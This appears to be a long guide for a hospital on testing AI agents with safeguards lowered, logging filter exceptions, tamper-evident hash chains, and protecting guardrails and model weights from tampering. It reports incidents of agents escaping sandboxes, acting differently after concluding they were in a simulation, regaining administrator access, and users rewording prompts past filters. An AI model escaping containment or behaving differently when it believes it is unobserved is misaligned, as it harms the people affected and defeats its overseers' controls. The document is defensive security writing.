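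A model may behave differently if it believes it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing the malicious package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. A high rate of attacks in a simulation could therefore overstate the danger outside it. Tests are also hard to disguise. In an AISI experiment in April, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

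OpenAI's package service was a compromise that let agents install ordinary software without a direct internet connection, but the agents escaped through it. If an agent can write to a copied website or package store, or send requests through it, that copy needs to be as secure as the test environment's outer boundary.

The evidence supports starting with full isolation and requiring a reason for each connection. AISI has moved towards this and now expects staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. A developer measuring the limits of an unreleased model may sometimes have a good enough reason to connect, but Larkmoor only wants to know whether one published flaw can be exploited on one copy of its portal, and the engineers can load the necessary tools beforehand.

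### A checklist for the portal test

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, covers tests with reduced or disabled safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, limiting the agent's permissions and practising an emergency shutdown. The following checklist draws on this advice and the failures above.

| Check | What Larkmoor confirms |
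|---|---|
| Network isolation | From the machine that runs the agent's commands, attempts to reach a public website, the live portal and other hospital systems all fail |
| Named targets | The agent's instructions list each permitted machine, and the network blocks all others |
| Achievable task | The agent may report that the attack doesn't work |
| No live credentials | The test machines hold no password or key that works anywhere else |
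| Stop procedure | The engineers have rehearsed ending the run, cutting the network and cancelling the project's key |
| Observer | Someone outside the project watches the run and can stop it without asking |
| Restoration | Afterwards, someone other than the two engineers confirms that the normal safeguards are back |

The network check is more complicated because the model runs on OpenAI's computers, and something at Larkmoor has to connect to them. The engineers can make that connection from a separate machine, which holds the API key, calls the model, passes the model's commands into the test network and collects the results. The machine that carries out the commands then needs no route to the internet. The engineers should repeat the network check before every session, because a colleague may have changed the network since the last one.

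Larkmoor should also give its test machines invented names ending in `.test`, an ending reserved for testing that no public website can use. This would prevent an invented name from coincidentally leading Claude to a real company again.

The published flaw might not affect Larkmoor's version of the portal, which would make the task impossible. If the engineers tell the agent only to "break in", it may keep looking for another way. They should tell it that "the flaw doesn't work here" is a useful result, and end the run after a fixed time.

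Clear instructions probably help a lot. Anthropic thinks Claude would likely have stayed off the internet if its prompt had explained which systems were in scope. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that normally accompany Codex cut agents' attempts to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. But if 8% of runs would otherwise go out of scope, about the share in AISI's test, even a hundredfold reduction would leave about eight such runs in 10,000. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The network should block outside targets whatever the agent has been told.

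The grant for the portal test requires a colleague to read the sessions each day, which is too slow while an agent is running attacks. Even OpenAI's new deadlines allow about an hour between detection and a pause, and Anthropic's malicious package ran on 15 systems in roughly that time. Larkmoor should have its network cut the connection automatically when the agent tries to reach anything not on the list. The observer can then decide whether the attempt was harmless. The engineers should run one session at a time, during working hours, so that the observer can follow it.

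A stopped test should not restart until someone can explain what happened. After the July outage, OpenAI closed the routes it had found, but agents found another within about a day of restarting. At Larkmoor, the head of security should approve any restart, because the two engineers will be under pressure to finish.

Restoring the safeguards includes cleaning up after the agents as well as turning the filters back on. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material left over from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there. After the last session, Larkmoor should copy the logs to a separate system, erase the test machines and any storage that a later agent could read, and cancel the project's key. Someone outside the project should then repeat the blocking test that the team ran when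 it turned Daybreak on.

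## Recording exceptions and reviewing them

The logs from the portal test will show Larkmoor what the agent did, but not who allowed it to run with weaker filters. The hospital needs three kinds of record to connect the two. A grant record contains the decision to allow an exception, a use record covers one request that the gateway handled under that exception, and a change record covers one change to a safety setting.

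Keeping separate records of grants, uses and changes lets a reviewer look for mismatches that a plain list of approved exceptions would not reveal. A change that neither a grant nor an approved baseline covers is an accidental gap or tampering. A use dated after its grant ended means that the expiry didn't work, and a grant with no uses may be access that nobody needs.

### From one answer to the person who approved it

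Suppose Ellen Marsh, a ward pharmacist, is reviewing October's overdose cases and the self-harm filter keeps blocking her questions. The security team gives her a higher threshold for two weeks. The table shows the grant, the change that put it into effect and one of her requests.

| | Grant record | Change record | Use record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | G-112 | C-2051 | U-88431 |
| Time | 6 November, 15:20 | 9 November, 08:52 | 12 November, 14:07 |
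| Who | Requester: Ellen Marsh. Approver: David Okoro, security team | Priya Nair, engineer | Ellen Marsh |
| Where | Ward assistant, Marsh's account only | Gateway rule for Marsh's account | Ward assistant, baseline version 14 with change C-2051 |
| What | Self-harm filter may let medium severity through | Old value: block medium and high. New value: block high | Output filter scored the reply medium for self-harm; gateway released it |
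| Reason | Review of October's overdose cases | Grant G-112 | Grant G-112 |
| End | 20 November, 18:00 | Gateway restores the old value on 20 November at 18:00 | Gateway deletes the full text on 12 December |
| Check | A second pharmacist reads the released replies each day | Nair sent one prompt that should pass and one that should not | Second pharmacist read it on 13 November |

In early December, a doctor finds a printed answer beside a ward computer, comparing the fatal doses of two drugs. The assistant prints a use number at the foot of every answer, so a reviewer looks up this one, U-88431. The record shows that version 14 would normally have blocked the answer. It also identifies grant G-112, which Okoro approved, so he can explain the decision to her. C-2051 shows that Nair applied the setting and that it matched the grant.

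The gateway should record each use of an exception before it releases the reply. If it released the reply first, a crash could leave that reply with no record. Logging also needs its own switch, so that turning off a filter can't turn off logging too.

An emergency override has no individual grant, so its use record should cite the standing rule that permits it and include the doctor's reason and the reviewer's verdict. Some changes happen outside the hospital. For example, Anthropic reserves the right to turn its classifiers back on for an exempt customer if it finds possible misuse. Larkmoor's gateway can't detect that directly, so whoever receives the notice has to enter a change record by hand. For OpenAI's Daybreak, the hospital's own software should record the access setting it sent with each request.

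### A log that reveals alterations

Someone who has misused a bypass may try to edit the records afterwards. Larkmoor can make this detectable by including in each log entry the hash of the one before:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(text of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1).

The three records above would form a short chain. The hashes here are invented and cut to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Its own hash |
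|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G-112 approved, ends 20 November | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | C-2051, threshold raised under G-112 | 7c1e | b804 |
| 3 | U-88431, medium-severity reply released | b804 | 29fa |

Suppose an administrator wants to hide a bypass that ran past its approved end date, and changes the end date in entry 1 to 30 November. The hash of the new text is e35d, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch between entries 1 and 2.

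A careful administrator would therefore recalculate every later hash. He puts e35d into entry 2, whose own hash becomes 41b7, and puts that into entry 3, whose hash becomes d690. The chain is consistent again, and an auditor who had only the log would find nothing wrong. But if Larkmoor had sent the hash 29fa to an outside party on 12 November, the auditor could compare it with d690 and know that someone had rewritten the log.

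*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that runs its own append-only log, so a copy of the hash outside the organisation is essential. The paper lists several places to put it. A timestamping service signs the hash with the time, without seeing the records. A transparency log is a public list that anyone can check and nobody can quietly edit, like the one for website security certificates. A blockchain spreads the copy over many computers. A hospital probably doesn't need a blockchain, because a timestamping service and an outside auditor who keeps the signed hashes would be enough to expose tampering by its own administrators.

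*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, adds a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The operator can then prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million by supplying only about 20 other hashes. Larkmoor could therefore show a regulator the record of one request without revealing any other patient's. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has only a draft format for hash-chained agent logs, and the draft includes no evaluation.

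Deleting a conversation containing patient data after 30 days would break a chain that included it, so Larkmoor can store the text separately and put only its hash in the log. It should add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise someone could hash likely questions about a patient until one matched the hash in the log.

The method has other limits. Once the administrator has recalculated the chain, the mismatch shows that the log has changed, but not which entry was changed, who changed it or what it said before. Larkmoor needs a backup copy to answer those questions. If the hospital sends out a hash only at midnight, an intruder at three in the afternoon can rewrite every entry made since the previous midnight without contradicting any outside copy. Sending a hash every hour would limit the exposure to about an hour's entries.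 The chain also can't show whether the reason recorded for an exception was true.

The most serious limit is that an event may never reach the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not guarantee that it will. Anthropic's contractor traffic went unlogged for almost a year, and a hash chain over the remaining logs would have passed every check. Larkmoor can look for missing entries by comparing counts from separate systems. If the model server counted 48,210 replies in a week and the gateway logged 48,198, someone should investigate the 12 missing entries.

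### Retention and privacy

A use record helps less if nobody can read the conversation behind it, but storing conversations creates a collection of patient data that an intruder could steal. The provider's logs raise the same conflict. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts and replies.

Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring instead. Both keep customer content out of those logs, except for images that OpenAI's software flags as possible child sexual abuse, which staff review. Zero Data Retention also overrides any request to store a conversation. Even with this setting, referral letters that Larkmoor's letter-drafting tool uploads to OpenAI's file storage stay there until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date set by the tool. An administrator can also turn off the organisation's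 privacy setting for a single project by choosing "None". Larkmoor should treat that choice as a safety setting and log any change to it.

OpenAI can withdraw these arrangements for particular models after giving the customer written notice. Under one replacement, OpenAI keeps encrypted content, which its staff read only if the law requires it. Under another, called Safety Retention, staff may read content that a classifier has flagged. A hospital that had told patients its provider kept nothing would then have to correct that statement.

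Providers want some record so they can detect an attack spread over many requests or several accounts. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days' data retention if they wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In November, Anthropic tested customer-held storage to try to ease the conflict over retention.

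OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related conversations together. For Zero Data Retention customers, the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but not the text, while the customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more.

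Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's technical guide, says the rollout began on 22 September. When a classifier refers a conversation or the system selects one as a sample, the system writes an encrypted copy to the customer's storage, and the customer must keep it for 30 days. Larkmoor may therefore have to store some conversations for 30 days under OpenAI's "zero retention", and the hospital's own privacy rules have to cover those copies.

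### When filtering and monitoring both lapse

A privacy setting can remove the protection that made a bypass acceptable. Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* has one registration form for modifying the content filters and another for modifying abuse monitoring. At Larkmoor, a developer whose questions keep getting blocked might submit the content filter form, while a privacy officer submits the one for abuse monitoring. Once Microsoft has approved modified monitoring, Larkmoor should plan as though nobody at Microsoft will read its prompts.

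Suppose 100 harmful requests arrive that the model would answer if they weren't filtered. The filter stops 95% of them, and monitoring later finds 60% of the rest. These figures are invented.

| | Answered | Found later | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and monitoring both on | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Monitoring off | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Filter off | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Both off | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The privacy officer may believe that her change raises the number of unnoticed answers from two to five. If the developer's form has already been approved, her change raises it from 40 to 100. Staff on the wards would see no difference, and without stored conversations the hospital might never learn what happened.

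Larkmoor should keep each deployment's filter and monitoring settings in the same record, and every bypass grant should name who will keep monitoring the traffic. The release software can then reject a change that turns off the filter if the grant names no one, or a change that turns off monitoring while a bypass is open.

OpenAI appears to apply a similar rule to its most sensitive model. It approves Daybreak and Zero Data Retention separately, but if requests to GPT-6 Cyber fail under Zero Data Retention, it tells customers to check that Private Safety Processing is set up. Its help page doesn't include this advice for GPT-6 Sol, the model in the portal test, so Larkmoor should supply its own monitoring for that test.

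### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

If Larkmoor treats patients in the European Union, the law may also determine how long it must keep some records. The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify dangerous situations or substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

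Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute describes the same minimum for deployers (organisations that use a system) under Article 26(6) of the Act.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as software that prioritises emergency patients, and the later one covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. A tool that only drafts letters is probably not high-risk, but an assistant that helps decide treatment could count as a medical device, so Larkmoor needs legal advice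 on each application.

Article 12 gives a minimum list of fields only for certain biometric systems, which identify people from features such as their faces. It doesn't mention grants or filter thresholds, so a hospital could comply with its wording and still be unable to say who approved a bypass. Larkmoor's three records would go further than Article 12 requires.

Larkmoor doesn't have to keep patient conversations for six months to meet a six-month minimum for event logs. It could keep the three records for a year or more and delete most conversation text after 30 days. A reviewer investigating in January could then find out who approved Marsh's bypass but couldn't read the answers it allowed. The hospital should therefore keep the text of replies released under a bypass until somebody has reviewed it. The portal test involves no patient data, so Larkmoor can keep its logs much longer.

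### What hospitals know about overrides

Hospitals have decades of experience with warnings that staff can override. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software may warn of an allergy, a high dose or a clash with another drug, and the doctor can usually override the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of these alerts and found that the share doctors overrode ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% across studies.

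Many of those overrides were correct. In one study of outpatients, reviewers judged 92% of the overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, but only 12% of the overrides of alerts about kidney function. Yet doctors overrode the two kinds at almost the same rate, 77.4% and 78.0%, as one would expect if dismissing alerts had become a habit. An override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of safety.

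Inappropriate overrides were also associated with more harm. In one intensive care study, reviewers found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. But only five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and sicker patients may account for part of the difference.

The reasons doctors gave were often routine. "Will monitor" was among the most common, but Poly and colleagues found no confirmation that the monitoring took place. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff overrode 95% of them, and the software had no reason recorded for 37.7%. Larkmoor should require a reason for each emergency override, but it shouldn't treat a choice from a menu as proof of careful thought.

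Poly and colleagues say that too many alerts desensitise doctors, but they cite earlier work for this rather than measuring it. Their review is therefore stronger evidence that overrides are common than that repetition causes them. Doctors may also override alerts because many are irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers checked 382 cases and judged only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose the cases from 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts may be higher.

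Overriding a medication alert is more like pressing Larkmoor's emergency button than using a grant like Marsh's, which needs an approver and lasts two weeks. The doctor is also trying to help a known patient, whereas some people who want to bypass a safety filter mean harm. Poly and colleagues couldn't assess bias in the studies because the study designs differed so much, and some studies judged only small samples of overrides. The percentages therefore don't predict how often Larkmoor's staff will press the button. They do suggest that the hospital should judge overrides by category, as the outpatient study did, and fix a filter that is usually wrong before blaming the people who override it. Users accept coding agents' approval prompts 97% of the time, which is a similar reason for caution.

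### Measures for a regular review

Larkmoor's security team can calculate five measures each month from the three records. The figures below are invented. The hospital's applications handle about 200,000 requests a month.

| Measure | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Open exceptions | 11 | 19 |
| Median age | 31 days | 74 days |
| Still active after their end date | 0 | 2 |
| Unused for 30 days | 2 | 8 |
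| Share of requests under an exception | 0.4% | 3.1% |

The number of open exceptions has nearly doubled, while their traffic has risen almost eightfold, from 800 requests a month to 6,200. According to the use records, 5,200 of these requests come from a single grant for the letter-drafting tool, because the self-harm filter keeps blocking discharge letters that describe injuries. The other exceptions account for only 0.5% of traffic. Larkmoor should test a new baseline for the letter-drafting tool and close its grant.

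The team should deal with the two expired grants first. Larkmoor's gateway ends the bypasses it controls, so the team should look for settings in a provider's console that nobody switched off. Of the eight unused grants, two may be emergency access that the hospital keeps ready on purpose, and the team should mark them as such. It can cancel the other six, since someone with a stolen login could use them.

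The median age hides very old exceptions. In September, one 410-day-old exception raised the mean age to 79 days but left the median at 31, so the team should also list the oldest. If managers are judged on the age of exceptions, they may close one and open an identical one to make it look newer, so Larkmoor should count age from when the first exception for the same purpose was granted.

The team should also read the conversations from every emergency override, but for large grants it can read a random sample. If 2% of the uses fall outside a grant's purpose, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. That figure holds only if the team draws the sample from the log instead of asking the exempt user for examples.

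## Protecting safety layers against tampering

Reading a random sample of conversations can expose someone who uses a grant for the wrong work, but not someone who loosens a filter without asking for a grant and then deletes the evidence. How much such a person can change depends mainly on their access. The table starts with the least access and assumes that Larkmoor runs a model on its own servers, with the gateway and filters on separate machines.

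| Who | What they can change or avoid | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Application developer | System instructions and the application's own checks | Gateway filters, trained refusals, logs |
| Holder of a stolen key | Nothing directly, but they get any bypass granted to the key's owner | The gateway's rules for that key, trained refusals, logs |
| Administrator | Filters, thresholds, permissions and local logs | A second approver, and alarms and log hashes kept elsewhere |
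| Intruder on the model server | Weights, serving software and anything in that server's memory | Filters on other machines, network limits, outside alarms |
| Someone who has copied the weights | Every layer outside the weights | Trained refusals, until further training removes them |

Anyone who steals an administrator's key gets that administrator's access. An intruder on the gateway could also turn off every filter at once, so Larkmoor should protect that machine at least as carefully as the model server.

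### Separating developers from guardrails

Larkmoor divides work between the application team and the security team. This separation of duties protects against mistakes as well as dishonesty. For example, a developer whose demonstration keeps failing can't lower a threshold to make it work.

The separation can fail even if every role on the settings page is correct. A developer who isn't allowed to edit thresholds may still be able to edit the script that releases new software. If that script runs under an account that can edit thresholds, the developer can change them by adding a line to the script. Larkmoor should therefore use one release account for the application and another for the guardrails, with a separate script for each. It should also check who can assign roles, since those people could give themselves the guardrail role. Developers still need to read the guardrail settings so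 that they can test against them.

For code that handles model weights and security systems, Anthropic makes a named team responsible for each critical part and requires extra reviews of some changes. Every change must also carry a cryptographic signature made with the engineer's private key. The release software can use the matching public key to check who made the change. Signing would make it hard for a Larkmoor developer to submit a change in a colleague's name, but it wouldn't stop a release that skips the check. At xAI, an employee got a prompt into service by going around the review. Larkmoor's release software must therefore reject unsigned changes as well as unapproved ones.

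### The stolen Azure keys

In July 2024 Microsoft's incident team found that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, according to Microsoft's May 2025 account of the case. They belonged to Azure customers who had left them exposed on a public platform.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December. When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, Masada reported in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the court had allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February the company named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that the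 network was a business in which some people built the tools, others sold access and the rest made the images. By May Microsoft was alleging that six people had built tools, another ten had used them, and the network had made thousands of abusive images.

The filters kept blocking users, who reworded their prompts to get past them, although Microsoft also alleges that the group altered what the services could do. The customers' keys gave the group working accounts at someone else's expense. At Larkmoor, a key with a bypass attached would be the most valuable one to steal.

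Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. Each application proves its identity to a central service and receives a token that works for an hour, so its code contains no permanent key that a developer could accidentally publish. A token stolen at a random moment works for another half hour on average, whereas a permanent key published in March might still work in July. But a thief who controls the application's server can keep requesting new tokens, so Larkmoor also needs to be able to cut off one application without stopping the other eleven.

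Anthropic lists decoys among its ways of spotting intruders. Larkmoor could leave a fake key in its code store and set off an alarm whenever anyone tried to use it. No legitimate program would use that key, so even one attempt would justify a phone call.

### Servers that need no key

Some operators leave their model servers open to anyone. Ollama, a popular program for running open models, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting can expose it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, a security company's research arm, describes 293 days of scanning with Censys, a firm that maps the internet. The scans found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

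That figure counts every host seen across the scans, so 175,000 servers were not necessarily open at once. Of these hosts, 36% appeared only once, and some may have been the same home computer under a new address. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. These hosts are the more serious problem because an attacker can rely on finding them again.

More than 48% of the hosts advertised support for tool calls, which shows that the model could request an action but not that anyone had connected a working tool. SentinelLABS found 201 hosts with prompt templates that contained instructions to ignore the model's safety rules. It calls this a minimum because it could see only the prompts that servers exposed. On most hosts, the model's trained refusals were probably the only safety layer, since Ollama doesn't come with the filters and monitoring of a cloud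 platform.

Anyone who can reach the interface of an open Ollama server can add, copy or create models as well as use them, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen reports that on 10 November the security company Rapid7 read the model lists on 7,675 open servers and found signs of outside interference on 4,209 of them (54.8%). Some servers listed models fetched from unfamiliar addresses. On 1,190 servers, the list included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which nobody can download, so these were presumably small models under false names.

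Some of the traces dated from June and were still there in November, so the owners had apparently not looked at their model lists for five months. Rapid7 sent no prompts to the models, and its count would miss any intruder who had deleted the evidence. Its one-day total also can't show whether the problem has shrunk since SentinelLABS's survey, which added up sightings over most of a year. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds had grown by 63% in nine months.

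The same mistake can expose the layers around a model. The security firm Intruder examined a million exposed services and found that many self-hosted AI projects have no login by default. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) describes more than 90 open installations of software for managing chatbots and agents, in government, finance and other sectors. A stranger could have rewritten their workflows, which is more control than Larkmoor allows its own developers. Larkmoor should scan its own addresses from outside the hospital every week, including any server that someone rented only for testing.

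### Approval by a second person

An administrator with a valid login can change the guardrails, so someone else has to protect them. Anthropic's two-party control is a well-documented example, although it protects model weights rather than filter settings. Employees must log in with a physical security key and give a reason to access the weights. A second person must authorise the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically.

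Requiring two administrators to approve a filter change reduces the risk from stolen accounts, as a rough calculation shows. Larkmoor has ten administrators, each with a 2% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. If the thefts are independent and any one administrator can change a filter alone, the chance that an attacker gains that power during the year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If a change needs two accounts, the chance falls to about 1.6%.

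The two people's failures may not be independent, since one convincing email could fool two people in the same office. A careless approver also weakens the control. If colleagues would approve half of an attacker's requests without noticing anything wrong, the figure rises from 1.6% to about 10%. The approver should therefore see the exact change. A request for "access to the gateway" gives David Okoro little to judge, but he can assess a request to raise the self-harm threshold for one named account until 20 November. The release software can then make only that change, so Priya Nair never needs a session with wider powers.

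Some repairs need an administrator session, and a time limit on access helps protect against stolen logins. If ten administrators have permanent access, a stolen login would work immediately during about 7,300 account-hours a month. If each has access only for the two half-hour sessions they need a month, the total falls to ten account-hours. Outside those sessions, a thief would have to request access, and a colleague might question the request.

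Two-party control is less reliable against dishonest insiders. Anthropic's 2025 standard covered "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights and can't request it. The standard excluded the risk from "sophisticated" insiders, who include anyone who can request access, and so the people who use two-party control. Anthropic's main claim for two-party control is that it makes one compromised account less likely to expose the weights. The company also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work.

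Anthropic requires equivalent controls from any company that hosts its models. The host must use multi-factor authentication, give staff only the access their role needs and have more than one person review code. It must approve access to model deployments, check that files are intact and keep Anthropic's systems logically separate. Anthropic also requires audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. It doesn't explain how it checks that hosts meet these requirements. Larkmoor could ask any firm that hosts its servers for recent evidence of each of these controls.

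### Alarms for changed guardrails

Requiring two approvals doesn't help if someone can change a filter without them. Larkmoor's systems should send an alert whenever anyone edits a guardrail, its policy, the permissions around it or its logging. The alerts should go to a separate account that the gateway's administrators can't edit. Otherwise, someone could turn off the alerts before turning off the filter. The alert system should also send a regular signal that it is working, and a missed signal should trigger a check.

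Staff will soon ignore an alarm that sounds for every approved change. Software can instead compare each change with the change records and the grants behind them, and alert the on-call engineer only when it finds no match. If Larkmoor makes 40 legitimate changes a month and two have a missing or incorrect record, the engineer investigates two alerts instead of 40.

Comparing the settings with the baseline once an hour is not enough. Someone could lower a threshold, send a few prompts and restore the original value five minutes later, and an hourly check would have about a one in twelve chance of detecting the change. An alarm triggered by the edit would catch it. Larkmoor still needs the hourly comparison in case someone makes an edit through a route that doesn't trigger the alarm.

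A server can also load its settings from read-only storage. A compromised application then can't save a lower threshold, and engineers have to make every change through a new release. This prevents accidental changes and stops attackers with limited access. An intruder with full control of the machine can usually undo the restriction, so the server also has to check its files against evidence that the intruder can't forge.

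### Signing a model and its settings

A digital signature provides that evidence. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification for signing models of any size and format. The signer first calculates a hash of every file. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the software then lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. The signer signs the manifest once to cover all the files listed in it.

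This is a shortened manifest for Larkmoor's version 14, with invented hashes cut to four characters. Larkmoor has added an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model without changing the main file.

| File | Hash | What a changed file could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 91be | Remove trained refusals |
| Adapter for clinic letters | 3f72 | Weaken refusals while the main weights still match |
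| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | c05a | Make the model misread words it should refuse |
| Prompt template, the fixed text around each message | 77d4 | Add a hidden instruction to every conversation |
| System instructions, revision 31 | 0ae9 | Remove the rule about hospital protocols |
| Filter weights, version 5.3 | b816 | Make the filter miss a whole category |
| Thresholds and tool permissions | 5d10 | Let more severe content through, or let the assistant edit records |

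Larkmoor could verify an eight-gigabyte weight file and still run an unsafe assistant if someone had edited one line of the threshold file. OpenSSF's format can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets in one signature, and an operator could also include its own filters and instructions. The supplier's signature can't cover what Larkmoor adds. NVIDIA, for example, signs its models just before publishing them, so its signature doesn't cover a hospital's thresholds or reveal tampering that happened before the signing.

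Suppose an intruder changes the threshold file so that it blocks only high-severity content. The file's hash becomes e2c7, which doesn't match the manifest. He can write e2c7 into the manifest, but then the manifest's signature will no longer be valid. He would need the signing key to produce a valid one, so Larkmoor should keep that key on a separate device that signs only after two people have approved the release.

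The specification also works without a long-lived key. With a service called Sigstore, the signer logs in to an account, and a temporary certificate links the signature to that identity. In either case, the person checking has to specify whose signature they expect. If Larkmoor accepted any valid signature, an intruder could alter the files and sign them as himself. IBM's instructions for its Granite models name the IBM account to expect and tell users to confirm that nobody has added, removed or modified a file. IBM still describes its signing feature as experimental.

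The check has to come before the server loads the model, because attackers can use some weight formats to hide code that runs when a program opens the file. Google (2025) warns of this and recommends checking signatures at every step, including when someone uploads a model to a public collection or selects it for deployment. At Larkmoor, the checking program would copy the files to read-only storage, hash them there and let the server load only those copies. If it hashed the originals instead, someone could swap a file between the check and the load. Hashing eight gigabytes at 500 megabytes a second takes about 16 seconds, which is too short a delay to justify skipping the check.

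Files with a valid signature can still be unsafe. Version 12's signature stays valid after Larkmoor withdraws the version because of a jailbreak, so an intruder could put the old files back. The checking program needs to check which version is currently approved as well as who signed it. Files outside the manifest are another risk. According to its package page, the signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, leaves out paths used by git, a program that tracks changes to files. The server should refuse to load anything from a folder that the signature doesn't cover. If Larkmoor's approvers accept a bad threshold, the signature will still be valid.

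### Changes after loading

Once the model is running, its weights and settings are in the server's memory. An intruder with full control of the machine could alter the weights there, attach another adapter or change a threshold inside the running filter. The files on disk would stay the same, so checking their hashes again would not reveal the change.

Larkmoor can make it harder to alter a running model by turning off features that load adapters into it and by removing debugging tools from the servers. Restarting from signed files clears any change that exists only in memory, so with a daily restart such a change would last at most 24 hours, unless the intruder still had access and made it again. The filters run on a different machine, so someone who has altered the model's memory still has to get its answers past them. To detect the change itself, Larkmoor needs to check the running service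 with test prompts or hardware attestation.

### Copied weights

Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights can avoid all these checks and run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Anthropic gives this as the reason for protecting its weights. The standard it adopted in 2025 was meant to stop most attempts at theft, including those by criminal groups and corporate spies, but not those by governments that target the company specifically.

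One of Anthropic's defences limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, copying them would take a long time, and unusual traffic would raise an alarm. In 2025 Anthropic called this control preliminary and said it still had to lower the limits.

If Larkmoor's model writes 200,000 replies a month at 400 tokens each and about four bytes a token, its server needs to send only about 11 megabytes of text a day. A daily limit of 100 megabytes would leave plenty of room for replies, and copying out eight gigabytes of weights would take 80 days. But the limit wouldn't protect copies on a backup disk or a developer's laptop, so Larkmoor would also have to restrict where staff may store the files.

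A hospital should consider whether theft matters enough to justify this. If the model is a free download, a thief gains nothing by stealing Larkmoor's copy. A version trained on clinic letters might reveal patient information, so it deserves more protection. For most open models, Larkmoor should worry more about someone replacing the weights than copying them.

### Strict controls in an emergency

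At two in the morning, a faulty filter update starts blocking every question that mentions a dose. Nair is on call and knows how to fix it, but she needs a second approval and Okoro is asleep. If he takes 40 minutes to respond and the assistant receives 300 requests an hour at night, about 200 requests arrive before he does. Around four of them would be urgent, at the rate used earlier for a filter outage. Delays like this also tempt staff to share logins or keep a secret administrator account, which would be more dangerous than the second-approval rule.

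A second approver on call shortens the wait. If each independently answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, at least one will answer within that time 99% of the time. An outage of the phone network or the login system could still prevent both from responding.

Larkmoor can prepare for that night by letting one person switch to a configuration that two people have already approved and signed. Nair could restore the previous version, apply version 15 or turn the assistant off, but she could not set a new threshold by herself. The gateway would immediately alert the head of security and end the override after four hours. Extending it would require a second person.

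An attacker with Nair's account could use the same override but would gain little. Going by Larkmoor's tests of version 15, the filter would catch 88% of harmful requests instead of 94%. This would last at most four hours, with an alarm already sounding. If one person could turn off the filter completely, it would catch none. Larkmoor has to keep the list of permitted versions up to date, because an old version may have a jailbreak that attackers now know.

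The hospital could keep an emergency account that works when the login system fails, with its security key in a locked cabinet at a staffed desk. The account should have only Nair's three choices. Staff should test it twice a year. Any use should trigger an alarm, and the key should be replaced the next day.

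## Checking that the approved configuration is running

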